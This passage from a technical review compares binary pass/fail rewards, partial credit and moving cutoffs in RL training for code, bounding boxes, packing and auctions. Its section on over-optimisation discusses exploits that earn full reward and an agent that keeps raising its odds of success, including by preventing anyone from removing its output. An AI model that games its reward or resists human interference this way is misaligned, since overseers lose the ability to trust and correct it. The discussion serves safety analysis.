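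The 36.5% figure is more stable, since it stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% throughout. In nearly two thirds of the problems with both kinds of attempt, therefore, the best helpful program scored at least as well as the best harmful one. The pass rate seems to give some indication of which failures are promising, but it is wrong often enough to be a poor guide.

### Close in score, far in substance

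One problem shows how this happens. The input is a grid of whole numbers, and for each cell the program must multiply all the *other* cells and return the remainder after dividing by 12345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into a single integer and divided it by each cell in turn. The arithmetic is right, and the program passed 84% of the tests, but on big grids the integer becomes so large that the program runs out of time. Another attempt took remainders as it went, which keeps the numbers small, but it contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Partial credit reinforced the first program and discouraged the second, although Li and colleagues consider the second the more useful starting point.

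A small change can't fix the slow program. It has to take remainders to run fast, but then it can no longer divide reliably, because 12345 shares factors with many of the numbers in the grid. The usual solution avoids division by building up running products from both ends of the grid, and a policy doesn't get closer to that solution by improving at the enormous-integer method.

A box with an IoU of 0.49 passes if it moves a pixel closer to the target, and every small movement in that direction raises its score. But a program that scores 0.84 may need only one symbol corrected to reach 1.0, or it may need an entirely different algorithm. When a high-scoring program is still far from correct, the all-tests rule loses less by treating all failures alike than the box examples suggest. In Russo's terms, a higher pass rate can have poor alignment with the outcome the designer wants.

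Someone with small grids could still use the slow program, and a contest with subtasks, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, might give it some points. If the designer wants a program that works on most inputs, the pass rate measures that goal better than the all-tests rule does, and the "harmful" label is wrong. But pass@1 and pass@16 count only programs that pass every test.

### Correcting for easy tests

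Wang and colleagues agree that the plain pass rate is a poor reward, but they attribute the problem to the mix of tests and try to fix it. When most tests are easy, a program can gain more by passing a few extra easy tests than by passing a hard one. They call this *cardinality bias* because it comes from the number of easy tests. Their example has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of the group's programs, and 10 hard tests, each passed by 20%.

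| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed, of 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed, of 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass/fail reward | 0 | 0 |
| Test pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Reward with harder tests weighted more | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Reward with weights also corrected for number | 0.13 | 0.41 |

In the fifth row, each test has a weight of e^(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass it. A hard test then counts about 4.5 times as much as an easy one, but there are ten times as many easy tests, so A still wins. In the last row, the method also divides each weight by a smoothed count of the tests with a similar ρ. Together, the 100 easy tests then have roughly the weight that a single easy test would have had, and B wins.

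Wang and colleagues explain the bias by noting that easy tests dominate the group's mean reward, which attempts have to beat. But the bias comes only from easy tests that a few programs fail, because a test that every program passes adds the same amount to each reward and to the mean. In a second example, a program passes the only hard test and 90 of 100 easy ones, yet gets a negative advantage under the difficulty weights because the average program passes 95 of the easy tests. The corrected weights make its advantage positive.

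Their full method, VeRPO, adds a separate advantage for passing every test. They trained Qwen3-8B with 10 attempts per problem in two settings. In one, the model writes a single program, while in the other it can revise its program after seeing test results, for up to four turns, and the full-pass reward shrinks by 5% with each turn used. In the single-program setting, VeRPO beat GRPO with a pass/fail reward by 1.26 points of pass@1, averaged over six benchmarks. With revisions, the average gain was 3.12 points, and on contest problems from Codeforces it was 8.83.

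They also trained versions with parts of the method removed. The table shows pass@1 in the setting with revisions, both on Codeforces and averaged over five benchmarks that include Codeforces.

| Reward in training | Codeforces | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail with GRPO | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| Test pass rate alone | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.2 | 51.7 |
| Corrected weights alone | 37.6 | 53.7 |
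| VeRPO's full-pass term alone | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| Full-pass term and test pass rate | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| Full-pass term and difficulty weights | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| Full-pass term and corrected weights (VeRPO) | 40.4 | 55.0 |

The plain pass rate did slightly worse than pass/fail, which fits the results of Li and colleagues, even though partial credit greatly reduced the share of groups without a learning signal. With pass/fail rewards, 60% to 70% of groups had no signal for most of training because all their attempts received the same reward.

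On Codeforces, VeRPO's full-pass term alone scores 34.7, about 3 points above ordinary GRPO, though both reward only complete passes. The gap may come from the discount for extra turns or from a difference in how the two methods scale their advantages. Partial credit adds the other 5.8 points of VeRPO's 8.8-point gain, and most of that depends on the correction for the number of easy tests. Adding the uncorrected pass rate to the full-pass term gains only 1.1 points.

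So the headline figure combines a favourable benchmark, a favourable setting and an improved pass/fail term. The setting probably matters most. When the model can revise its work, a reward for each version shows which revisions helped, whereas a pass/fail reward is the same for four failed versions whether or not they improved. For a model that writes one program and stops, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, the relevant gain is 1.26 points. VeRPO also helped a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 55.9 over four benchmarks, compared with 52.3 with GRPO.

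The correction doesn't guarantee a better ranking of failures like those in the grid problem. It would favour the more promising program only if that program passed some of the tests that most others failed. A program with the right algorithm but a bug that makes every output wrong passes no tests, so it gets no reward however the tests are weighted.

### A gain, a loss and a difference in timing

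*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a gain from using the uncorrected pass rate as the reward. After 100 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.0 on the benchmark LiveCodeBench V5 with the pass-rate reward and 59.2 with a reward that was positive if all tests passed and negative otherwise. The model apparently started from about 53, so it gained about 8 points with partial credit and about 6 with pass/fail.

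The same paper gives two more arguments for partial credit, but neither adds much. The first is that average rewards were higher during training. A program's pass rate can never be lower than its pass/fail reward, so this would be true even if the two policies were identical. The second is that the rewards varied less. A reward that jumps between a negative and a positive value will vary more than one between 0 and 1, and GRPO rescales both before using them.

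*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, lists partial credit among the approaches that failed. In a test with a 24-billion-parameter model, a reward proportional to the tests passed left fewer groups in which every program scored the same, so training discarded only a third as much data for this reason as with pass/fail. After 250 steps, however, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with pass/fail. The paper suggests that partial credit misleadingly rewards incorrect programs and is sensitive to minor inconsistencies between implementations.

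The pass-rate policy's answers also lengthened more slowly. Elsewhere in the paper, longer answers go with higher rewards until a length limit takes effect. A brute-force program that passes most of the tests may take less reasoning to find than a correct one, so partial credit could weaken the incentive to reason for longer. This explanation would fit both results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect.

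Differences in training length could explain why these results disagree. The gain came after 100 steps, the loss after 250, and the runs with no benefit lasted 768. In the longest runs, partial credit led early, but the all-tests-passed reward caught up. This pattern is rough because steps aren't comparable across batch sizes and models, but it makes a short comparison a poor basis for choosing a reward for a long run. *Klear-Reasoner* would need to show the same gap after several hundred more steps to support that choice.

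*Klear-Reasoner*'s main recipe also includes a second training term, absent from Li and colleagues' training, that makes the model imitate its own correct answers. If the comparison used this term, it gave full passes extra weight, much like VeRPO's full-pass term. Some of *Klear-Reasoner*'s training problems also had faulty tests that rejected correct programs, and partial credit reduces the penalty for those programs.

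Differences in design may explain why Li and colleagues' weighting of the tests failed and VeRPO's succeeded. Li and colleagues fixed their weights before training, using the pass rates of three models, and sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard groups of roughly equal size. If nine tenths of a problem's tests are easy, this sorting will probably label some of them hard. VeRPO recalculates its weights from each new group of attempts, so the weights change as the policy improves. It also keeps the full-pass term, which Li and colleagues' weighted reward lacked.

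Other systems use partial credit without testing that choice. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. A program earns a point for each reference test it passes. When the system rewards the model's own tests, though, it counts a program as correct only if it passes every reference test. Code accuracy rose by 5.3%, but the two kinds of training happened together, so the gain can't be attributed to partial credit.

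### Bars below 100%

None of these experiments tried a simple intermediate option, a pass/fail reward with a cutoff below 1.0, such as 80% of the tests. A lower cutoff would make passes far more common. If tests failed independently and a policy's programs passed each one 90% of the time, they would pass at least 40 of 50 tests 99% of the time, but all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

An 80% bar is probably too easy to be useful. The enormous-integer program passes 84% of its tests, so it would get the same reward as a correct program, and training would not push a policy that had learned to write it toward a better solution. On the many problems where over 90% of the tests are easy, a program could clear the bar without passing any hard ones. A bar slightly below 100%, such as 98%, makes more sense as protection against unreliable tests than as a source of partial credit.

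The reward in *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter model, comes closest to an intermediate cutoff. It borrows the idea of subtasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Several models attempt each problem, and the designers group its tests into difficulty levels by how often those models pass them. In the strict version, a program earns the points for a level only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones. The soft version divides each level's points equally among its tests, and a program earns the points for each test it passes.

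Suppose a problem has 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tests, and each level is worth a third of the reward. A program that passes all the easy tests, 29 medium ones and no hard ones gets 0.33 in the strict version and 0.66 in the soft one, while its plain pass rate is 0.89. If it also fails one easy test, the strict reward drops to 0 and the soft one falls by less than 0.01. The strict version still applies an all-tests rule within each level, so a program can lose a level's whole share of the reward by failing one test.

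*MiMo* adopted a difficulty-based reward for its final training. It plots both versions of this reward against the all-tests rule but gives no scores for the comparison. This design inspired the weighted reward that failed for Li and colleagues, who caution that *MiMo*'s details are not public and that their version may not reproduce it.

*RefineRL* (2026) uses another method to bring the pass-rate reward closer to the all-tests rule. It runs the tests in order, takes the share passed before the first failure, and squares it. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the reward, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.19, so the incentive to improve is strongest near a full pass. The reward depends heavily on the order of the tests. With 100 tests, a program that fails only the last one gets 0.98, while one that fails only the first gets 0. If the tests run from small inputs to large ones, the slow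 grid program still gets 0.71.

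## Experiments that move the cutoff during training

Several teams have tried raising the cutoff as the policy improves, so that a weak policy gets some passes early on and a stronger one can still earn more reward by improving.

### Why a fixed cutoff suits one stage of learning

A group of N independent attempts is split between passes and fails, and so gives a learning signal, with probability

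1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

With groups of eight, this is 8% at a pass probability of 0.01, 99% at 0.5 and 34% at 0.95.

Suppose a box policy's IoUs follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.1, and training slowly raises their mean. The table gives, for each of two cutoffs, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and fails.

| Mean IoU | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | under 0.01% |
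| 0.5 | 99% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 95% |

At a mean of 0.3, only the looser cutoff gives any signal, and at 0.8 the stricter one gives nearly all of it. A designer who switched to the stricter cutoff at a mean between 0.6 and 0.7 would lose little signal. The switch is harder to time in a real run because some images are much easier than others, so the same policy's results on different images can span every row of the table.

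### The case for a 50% pass rate

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, argue that training should aim for a pass rate of 50%. They show that four measures of the signal all peak there: the chance that a group contains both passes and fails, the entropy of a single pass/fail result (how unpredictable it is), the total squared size of the group's advantages, and the number of ways to pair a pass with a fail. The last two are both proportional to k(N − k) for k passes in N attempts, so only three of the measures are distinct.

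The peak is also broad, so missing the target by 25 percentage points makes little difference. A group with two passes in eight has 12 pass-fail pairs, compared with 16 for an even split, and at a pass probability of 0.25 about 90% of groups still contain both passes and fails.

These measures show how much signal there is, but not whether it points to the real goal. If the cutoff equals a policy's own median score, the policy passes half the time, even if it draws useless boxes. Zhu and colleagues express a similar reservation, calling 50% "a reward-side signal target, not a global curriculum optimum".

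Their own method does not change the definition of success. When only one or two of eight attempts at a task pass, the policy tries again from partway through a successful attempt, and when six or seven pass, from partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the ordinary method's best score of 27.4% after 170 steps instead of 300. Its own best score was 29.5%.

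A smaller experiment on maths problems suggests that more split groups don't always mean faster learning. A version that always replayed half of the earlier attempt produced 85 split groups per step and took 131 steps to reach its peak training score. A version that adjusted how much it replayed to bring the pass rate closer to 50% produced 80 and took 110 steps. Ordinary training produced 66 and took 211 steps.

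Moving a cutoff can also bring the pass rate near 50%, but it changes what counts as success. The extra signal is useful only if learning to pass the temporary cutoff helps the policy pass the final one.

### Tightening the tolerance on a schedule

Robotics researchers moved the cutoff during training before the idea spread to language models. If a robot hand's final position varies around its goal with a standard deviation of 5 cm in each of three directions, the hand lands within 10 cm of the goal 74% of the time, within 5 cm 20% of the time and within 1 cm only 0.2% of the time. A tolerance of 1 cm would give this robot almost nothing to learn from, but it would work well once the standard deviation had shrunk to 1 cm.

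Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning*, trained a robot arm to reach many goals while a continuous function gradually tightened the required precision. They compared several such functions, in simulation and on a real arm, and found that a suitable one gave better results sooner than a static schedule. The survey *Curriculum Learning* (2021) describes another approach, which keeps the goal fixed and makes the task easier at first by starting the robot near the goal, then progressively farther away. This resembles the replay method of Zhu and colleagues.

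In *One RL to See Them All*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2025) raised the cutoff in steps while training vision-language models to draw boxes. The cutoff is an IoU of 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15%, and 0.99 for the rest. On the 100-pixel sliding box, these allow shifts of up to 8 pixels, 2 pixels and half a pixel. A box that reaches the cutoff earns its IoU instead of a flat 1, so more accurate boxes still earn more after passing.

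They compared five settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, testing it on photographs with several objects.

| Cutoff during training | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | Learns quickly, then gets worse |
| 0.99 throughout | More stable, but learns much more slowly |
| 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85 | Levels off |
| 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Slow at the start |
| 0.85, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Best overall |

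The last row and the run at 0.99 end with the same cutoff, so comparing them isolates the benefit of an easier first quarter of training. The last two rows differ only in the first tenth, when one requires 0.9 and the other 0.85. The effect of such a small change is a little surprising.

The cause of the decline at 0.5 is also unclear. In example images, the model's boxes first became more accurate and later drifted among several loose fits around the object. Ma and colleagues attribute this to loose boxes earning similar rewards. But a box at 0.9 still earned more than one at 0.6, and if every attempt in a group passed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have enlarged that difference. A single failed attempt in the group would shrink the difference, because its score of 0 would raise the standard deviation. This may explain part of the drift, but the experiment doesn't show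 how much.

### Raising the cutoff when the policy is ready

A preset schedule can move the cutoff too early for a weak model. *Vision-R1* (2026) trains models to find objects and can switch to stricter reward criteria partway through. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was relatively weak at the task, average precision rose from 17.7 before training to 26.6 with the original criteria throughout, but only to 23.3 with a switch at the halfway point. The early switch also lowered precision at an IoU of 0.75 from 27.8 to 25.2, so the stricter criteria did not even produce tighter boxes. The paper reports that a stronger model, Griffon-G-7B, did benefit from switching, and it recommends switching later for weaker models, or not at all.

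Yang and colleagues let the policy's performance decide when to move. Their method looks at the last 30 training steps and raises the IoU cutoff only when all three of these conditions hold:

- the pass rate is high enough, at 80% for cutoffs below 0.6 and 75% for the next ones;
- the pass rate is steady from step to step, with a standard deviation of at most 0.20 at first and 0.35 later;
- the mean IoU exceeds the cutoff by at least 0.10.

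With the default settings, the cutoff rises from 0.30 to 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. After each move, the method discards the older half of its records so that they don't distort the next decision. The required pass rates are well above 50%, but waiting for them does little harm, since a group of eight still contains both passes and failures 83% of the time at a pass probability of 0.8.

They tested the method on skin photographs, heel X-rays and thyroid ultrasound scans, using a 3-billion-parameter model, groups of eight and three random seeds. Each cell gives the percentage of test boxes that reach an IoU of 0.5, followed by the percentage that reach 0.8.

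| Training | Skin | Heel | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 3.4 | 13.6 / 1.6 | 9.7 / 1.3 |
| Imitating the true boxes | 90.3 / 74.2 | 92.0 / 45.2 | 62.4 / 28.7 |
| Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | 64.7 / 18.6 | 66.8 / 4.2 | 43.0 / 10.9 |
| Preset three-stage schedule | 88.9 / 64.4 | 67.6 / 25.1 | 43.5 / 15.6 |
| Raw IoU | 92.9 / 69.3 | 74.2 / 11.5 | 57.2 / 21.9 |
| Cutoff raised when ready | 94.5 / 76.0 | 94.2 / 47.4 | 66.2 / 29.6 |

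The moving cutoff beats the fixed one by 23 to 30 points even when scored at 0.5, the cutoff used to train the fixed run. The two runs differ in both their starting and final cutoffs, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two. A run that started at 0.3 and ended at 0.5 would do so. Yang and colleagues attribute the fixed run's results to groups in which every attempt failed. This explanation is plausible for the thyroid scans, where the untrained model passed less than 10% of the time, but less convincing for the skin photographs, where it passed 36% of the time. If the skin photographs were all equally hard, 97% of groups would contain both passes and failures from the start.

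A hard cutoff, moved at the right times, also beat the raw IoU on all three datasets, by 36 points at 0.8 on the heel X-rays. This is strong evidence that a graded reward doesn't always work better. Yang and colleagues suggest that early boxes differed too little in IoU to guide the updates, but GRPO rescales small differences, so this can't be the whole explanation. GRPO may make poor use of raw IoU, since it also did badly with that reward in the ImageNet experiment with fixed cutoffs, while a different update rule did well.

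Imitation of the true boxes comes within about 4 points of the moving cutoff throughout the table. At 0.8, the gaps are 0.9 to 2.2 points, no larger than the variation between seeds. Yang and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning because the model also explains its answer, but imitation achieves much of the apparent gain over the fixed cutoff without using a reward.

The comparison with a preset schedule doesn't show whether the trigger helps. Yang and colleagues adapted the three-stage schedule of Ma and colleagues but don't state which cutoffs they used, so the gap could come from those values rather than from the timing. Their tests of individual settings are also hard to reconcile. In one test on the skin photographs, a constant step of 0.25 gave 77.1% at an IoU of 0.5. In another, a first step of 0.25 and a later step of 0.20 gave 93.1%. Both rules move the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.55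 and then to its limit of 0.80, so the later step is never used and something else must explain the 16-point difference.

Ma and colleagues tested a simpler trigger and found no clear advantage over their preset schedule. The cutoff started at 0.5 and moved up one notch after any step in which more than a target share of boxes passed, and down one notch if fewer did. They tried targets of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At 90%, the cutoff stalled around 0.85. At the lower targets, including 50%, it reached 0.99 too early and training became unstable.

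This trigger could raise the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.99 in ten steps, whereas the one in the medical experiment used 30 steps of results and also required stability and a margin. The failure may therefore be due more to raising the cutoff too quickly than to using a trigger. Ma and colleagues also monitored these runs by the share of boxes above 0.5, which would miss most of the precision a stricter cutoff adds.

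### A cutoff that follows the policy's own scores

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) sets the cutoff at a percentile of the policy's recent scores. The task is to pack items into the smallest possible rectangle or box, and the score compares the result with an ideal square or cube, so a perfect packing scores 1. The cutoff is, for example, the 75th percentile of the last 250 scores. A packing that scores above it gets +1, and one that scores below it gets −1. Ties get +1 or −1 at random, because otherwise the policy could keep earning rewards by repeating its usual result. A perfect packing always gets +1.

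Moving the cutoff is meant to copy a benefit of self-play training in games such as chess, where the opponent is always as strong as the player. Cutoffs at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles give pass rates of roughly 50%, 25% and 10%, however good the policy becomes.

Laterre and colleagues trained neural networks, combined with a search through possible moves, on problems with 10 items. During training, a cutoff at the 75th percentile worked best, and all three percentile cutoffs worked better than the raw score. The researchers then tested the networks without the search on problems of several sizes.

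| Reward in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, every percentile clearly beats the raw score. In two dimensions, the differences are small, and the 75th percentile comes last at both sizes even though it did best in training. The 50th percentile is the safest choice across the table, which gives the 50% target some support.

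The ranked reward probably helped because the raw scores are close together. In two dimensions, a perfect packing scores 1 and the next best 0.96, a small difference for the network to learn from, while the ranked reward can separate them by 2. GRPO would have rescaled the raw scores, but this method did not. The experiment also had no run with a fixed cutoff, so we can't tell whether the gains came from moving the cutoff or just from having one.

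When all problems share one percentile cutoff, even an excellent attempt at a hard problem can earn −1, because some sets of items pack badly whatever the policy does. Laterre and colleagues tried to avoid this by using repeated attempts at the same problem, but saw no improvement, probably because their problems were similar in difficulty. For more varied tasks, the cutoff could be the median of each group of attempts. With the eight sliding boxes, the four closest would pass and the other four would fail.

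When scores are noisy, a median cutoff mislabels a large share of attempts throughout training, because it rises with the policy and always lies where the scores are most crowded. A fixed cutoff has this problem only while the policy's scores are passing through it.

### Problems that moving the cutoff can create

A policy may learn habits under a loose cutoff that fail under a stricter one, such as the oversized boxes that Ni and colleagues blamed on a cutoff of 0.3. If a policy always enclosed the object in a box of three times its area, its IoU would be 0.33. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, the cutoff would stay at 0.3, because a mean IoU only 0.03 above it is too little to trigger a move. Every attempt would pass, so the policy would have no signal to change. A preset schedule would raise the cutoff to 0.45, but then every box would fail, and the policy would still have no signal to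 change. Yang and colleagues' good results suggest that policies didn't often get stuck this way, perhaps because the model's boxes varied enough.

Loss of variety can make it harder to adapt to a higher cutoff, even if the policy has learned no bad habit. When a policy usually passes, the reward favors reducing its spread, which leaves fewer attempts that could reach the next cutoff. Suppose the mean IoU is 0.55 when the cutoff rises from 0.45 to 0.60. With a spread of 0.12, about a third of attempts still pass, and nearly all groups of eight contain both passes and failures. With a spread of 0.03, the same increase leaves only 5% of attempts passing and about a third of groups with both outcomes.

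Changing the reward also makes earlier predictions of it wrong. Suppose a policy passes 80% of the time, and a stricter cutoff reduces this to 34%. A separate network that supplies the baseline will keep predicting about 0.8 until it adapts. If the prediction is used only as a baseline, the error doesn't bias the average update, but it roughly doubles the mean squared difference between reward and baseline, which makes the updates noisier. GRPO avoids the problem by calculating a new baseline from each group.

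Outdated labels are a greater risk for the packing method because its network's predictions also guide the search for moves. The method trains on the last 500 games and adds only 50 at a time, so some labels date from ten rounds earlier. If the cutoff has since risen from 0.85 to 0.90, an old packing that scored 0.88 is still labeled +1, while a new one with the same score is labeled −1. Recalculating the labels from stored raw scores before each update would fix this.

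The final cutoff in a schedule can still hide differences between passing predictions. With a final IoU cutoff of 0.80, a perfect 100-pixel box and one that is 11 pixels out of place get the same reward. A final cutoff of 0.99 hides almost no differences, but if the annotator drew the true box one pixel out of place, a perfect prediction has an IoU of 0.98 and fails. In code generation, Li and colleagues tried switching from partial credit to a rule that all tests must pass. This rule hides no differences in score between passing programs, but the switch brought no lasting gain.

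## Observations of where trained policies settle

Training with a pass/fail reward does little to improve a policy that already passes nearly every time, because further gains in quality barely change its pass rate. Trained policies should therefore settle slightly above their cutoffs. The distance depends on how much their attempts vary and on whether raising quality further has any downside.

### How much margin to expect

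Suppose a policy's scores follow a bell curve with spread σ, training can adjust the mean m, and raising the mean by one unit costs k units of reward. The average net reward is Φ((m − c)/σ) − km. It peaks above the cutoff, at the point where a small rise in the mean gains exactly what it costs:

φ(z)/σ = k, with z = (m − c)/σ.

| Spread of scores | Cost of raising the mean by 0.01 | Best margin above the cutoff | Pass rate |
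|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 97.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 95.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 99.8% |

How far a policy's average score settles above the pass mark depends more on the spread of its scores than on the effort needed to raise them. Doubling the spread from 0.05 to 0.10 widens this margin more than a tenfold cut in effort does. A policy that can make its attempts more consistent can also settle closer to the pass mark, so scores should cluster tightly just above it mainly when the policy is consistent and higher quality takes a lot of effort.

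If higher quality involves no trade-off, training has almost no effect on a policy's mean score once it is a few standard deviations above the cutoff. Scores may still cluster just above the cutoff, because most early passes fall there. When a policy's mean is one standard deviation below the cutoff, 58% of its passes score within half a standard deviation above it. These passes earn the same reward as the rarer excellent ones. If the policy learned to imitate all its passes in proportion, its new mean would be only about half a standard deviation above the cutoff. A cluster just above the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that higher quality involved a trade-off.

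### Whether a pass mark limits over-optimisation

The weak incentive above the pass mark could be an advantage, because a policy that maximises a score may find outputs for which the score no longer reflects what the designer wanted. A pass mark seems to produce what the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

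The usual reply is that an agent maximising its *chance* of passing is still a maximiser. If its task is to produce at least 100 working parts, it can make 110 in case some are faulty, then test them again, then prevent anyone from removing them. Each step makes success slightly more likely, so the agent has no reason to stop unless it is penalised for effort.

This reply is strong for an agent that plans by comparing probabilities of success, but weaker for a policy merely shaped by training. Once such a policy passes 99.9% of the time, all the samples in nearly every group pass, so GRPO almost never pushes it towards further certainty. The two cases can overlap, since a language model might learn to plan this way during training and keep doing so afterwards.

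A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation more directly. It chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the actions a trusted base policy would take, so no outcome can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. With q at 10%, an exploit that the base policy tries once in a million attempts would occur at most once in 100,000.

If the top 10% of a base policy's attempts pass, perfectly imitating those passes reproduces the distribution of that top 10%. Policy-gradient training with the same cutoff doesn't hold the policy to that distribution. Any policy that always passes earns the full reward, including one that uses an exploit every time. If honest work can't reach the cutoff, only the exploit earns a reward. A pass mark removes most of the incentive to score above it, but it doesn't keep the policy close to trusted behaviour.

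### Boxes and clicks

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of clustering just above a training cutoff, such as a detailed histogram of the graded scores on both sides of it. The closest evidence comes from the ImageNet experiment of Ramasubramanian and colleagues. Subtracting the shares of boxes above successive IoU thresholds gives a rough distribution of IoU scores for each policy.

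| Reward in training | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 22% | 48% | 28% | 2% |
| Pass/fail at 0.75 | 22% | 15% | 39% | 24% |
| IoU itself | 22% | 15% | 24% | 39% |

For both pass/fail policies, the most common IoU band is the one directly above their own cutoff, while for the policy trained on the IoU it is the highest band. Since a tighter box has no obvious disadvantage here, the pass/fail policies seem to settle there because they have no incentive to improve further, not because anything pushes them back toward the cutoff.

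The bands are too wide to show how close the boxes lie to the cutoff. For the 100-pixel sliding box, the band from 0.5 to 0.75 covers shifts of 15 to 33 pixels. The table also describes only each policy's most likely box, not the sampled boxes that earned the rewards in training. The sampled boxes probably score lower on average, so they may lie closer to the cutoff.

For models that click on screens, the equivalent measurement would be the distance of each click from the centre of its button. It would test *UI-AGILE*'s claim that a pass/fail reward teaches a model where the button's edge is. Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and the clicks scatter sideways with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. If the policy aims 20 pixels inside the left edge, 97.7% of its clicks hit the button. Aiming at the centre adds only 2.3 points, so clicks could settle well off centre without lying right on the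 edge.

Some graded rewards would hardly change this. In a separate experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained clicking models with 1 point for hitting the target, up to 1 for closeness to its centre and 0.5 for a readable answer. The closeness term is 1 − (d/D)², where d is the distance from the centre of the target and D is the largest possible distance, both in fractions of the screen. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide with a 100-pixel button in the middle, moving a click from the button's side edge to its centre adds only 0.0003 to the reward, while a click just outside the button loses the full point for hitting the target.

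The formula came from the released code of an earlier project, whose paper gives (1 − d/D)² instead. The paper's version would add 0.036, about 100 times as much. The evaluation counts clicks inside the target and reports total rewards, but neither measure shows where in the button the clicks fall.

### Auctions that pay most at the edge

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid, so the best result is to win by the smallest possible margin. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained bidding policies in simulated first-price auctions. Each episode had five auctions against a rival that always bid 5. The most a policy could earn per episode was 25, or 5 per auction, which implies that each win was worth 10 before subtracting the bid.

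Near the rival's bid, bidding 0.1 too much costs 0.1, while bidding 0.1 too little gives up nearly 5. A policy whose bids have a spread of 0.5 should therefore aim for about 5.85, which would earn 19.6 per episode. With a spread of 0.1, the smallest the design allowed, it should aim for about 5.24 and would earn 23.6.

The policies' starting bids had a mean of 10 and a spread of 0.5, so they won every auction but made no profit on average. In the most stable set-up, twelve runs levelled off at a reward of around 20 per episode, or 4 per auction. Their winning bids must have averaged 6 or less, so these policies moved most of the way to the edge, and their earnings fit a margin of roughly the predicted size. This is an inference from rewards, since Kumar and colleagues plot the policies' earnings but not their bids.

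Many of the other runs failed. The table shows results after 500 updates with a fixed learning rate, which scales the size of each update. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method, and the actor-critic method adds a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards.

| Method | Learning rate | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | 6 | All improved briefly, then collapsed |
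| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 4 collapsed early, 2 stayed at a low reward |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | 6 | None ever averaged as much as 1 per episode |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 | All learned slowly without collapsing |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | 3 | All improved, then collapsed |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | 3 | All collapsed early |

Collapsed runs earned at least 5 per episode at their peak but averaged less than 1 over the last 100 updates. Kumar and colleagues explain that a single update near the edge can push most bids below 5. The policy then loses every auction and earns zero reward. Without a baseline, zero rewards produce no update, so the policy stays where it is, as it does when every attempt in a GRPO group fails.

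The evidence that update size matters is stronger than the evidence that policies are drawn to the edge. When the researchers capped the size of each update, all 18 REINFORCE runs and 6 of 9 actor-critic runs were still earning at least 5 per episode at the end. But the runs at 10⁻⁵ failed without ever making a worthwhile profit, so they can't have settled near the edge first. Large updates may have carried some policies past the profitable range.

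For the actor-critic method, the paper also attributes collapse to the critic's errors. Shortly before one collapse, the critic valued losing bids above narrow wins, although narrow wins were actually worth more. The same check suggests that the policy was already failing, at least in the situation examined. Its expected gain from the last auction was only 0.013, although a narrow win would have brought almost 5, so it was winning about one time in 400. So the critic's error may have been partly a result of the collapse.

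### Answer lengths under a limit

A length limit is a cutoff, and shortening the reasoning to stay well under it is likely to cause more mistakes. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, for a given question and model, both very short and very long answers are less often correct. If a policy's accuracy depends on long reasoning, its answers should therefore use most of the permitted length, leaving a margin for variation in length.

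In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on competition maths with a hard limit on answer length, measured in tokens (word pieces). A correct answer within the limit earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0. The table gives the average answer length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an easier test, MATH-500, and a harder one, AIME 2024. Both tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens.

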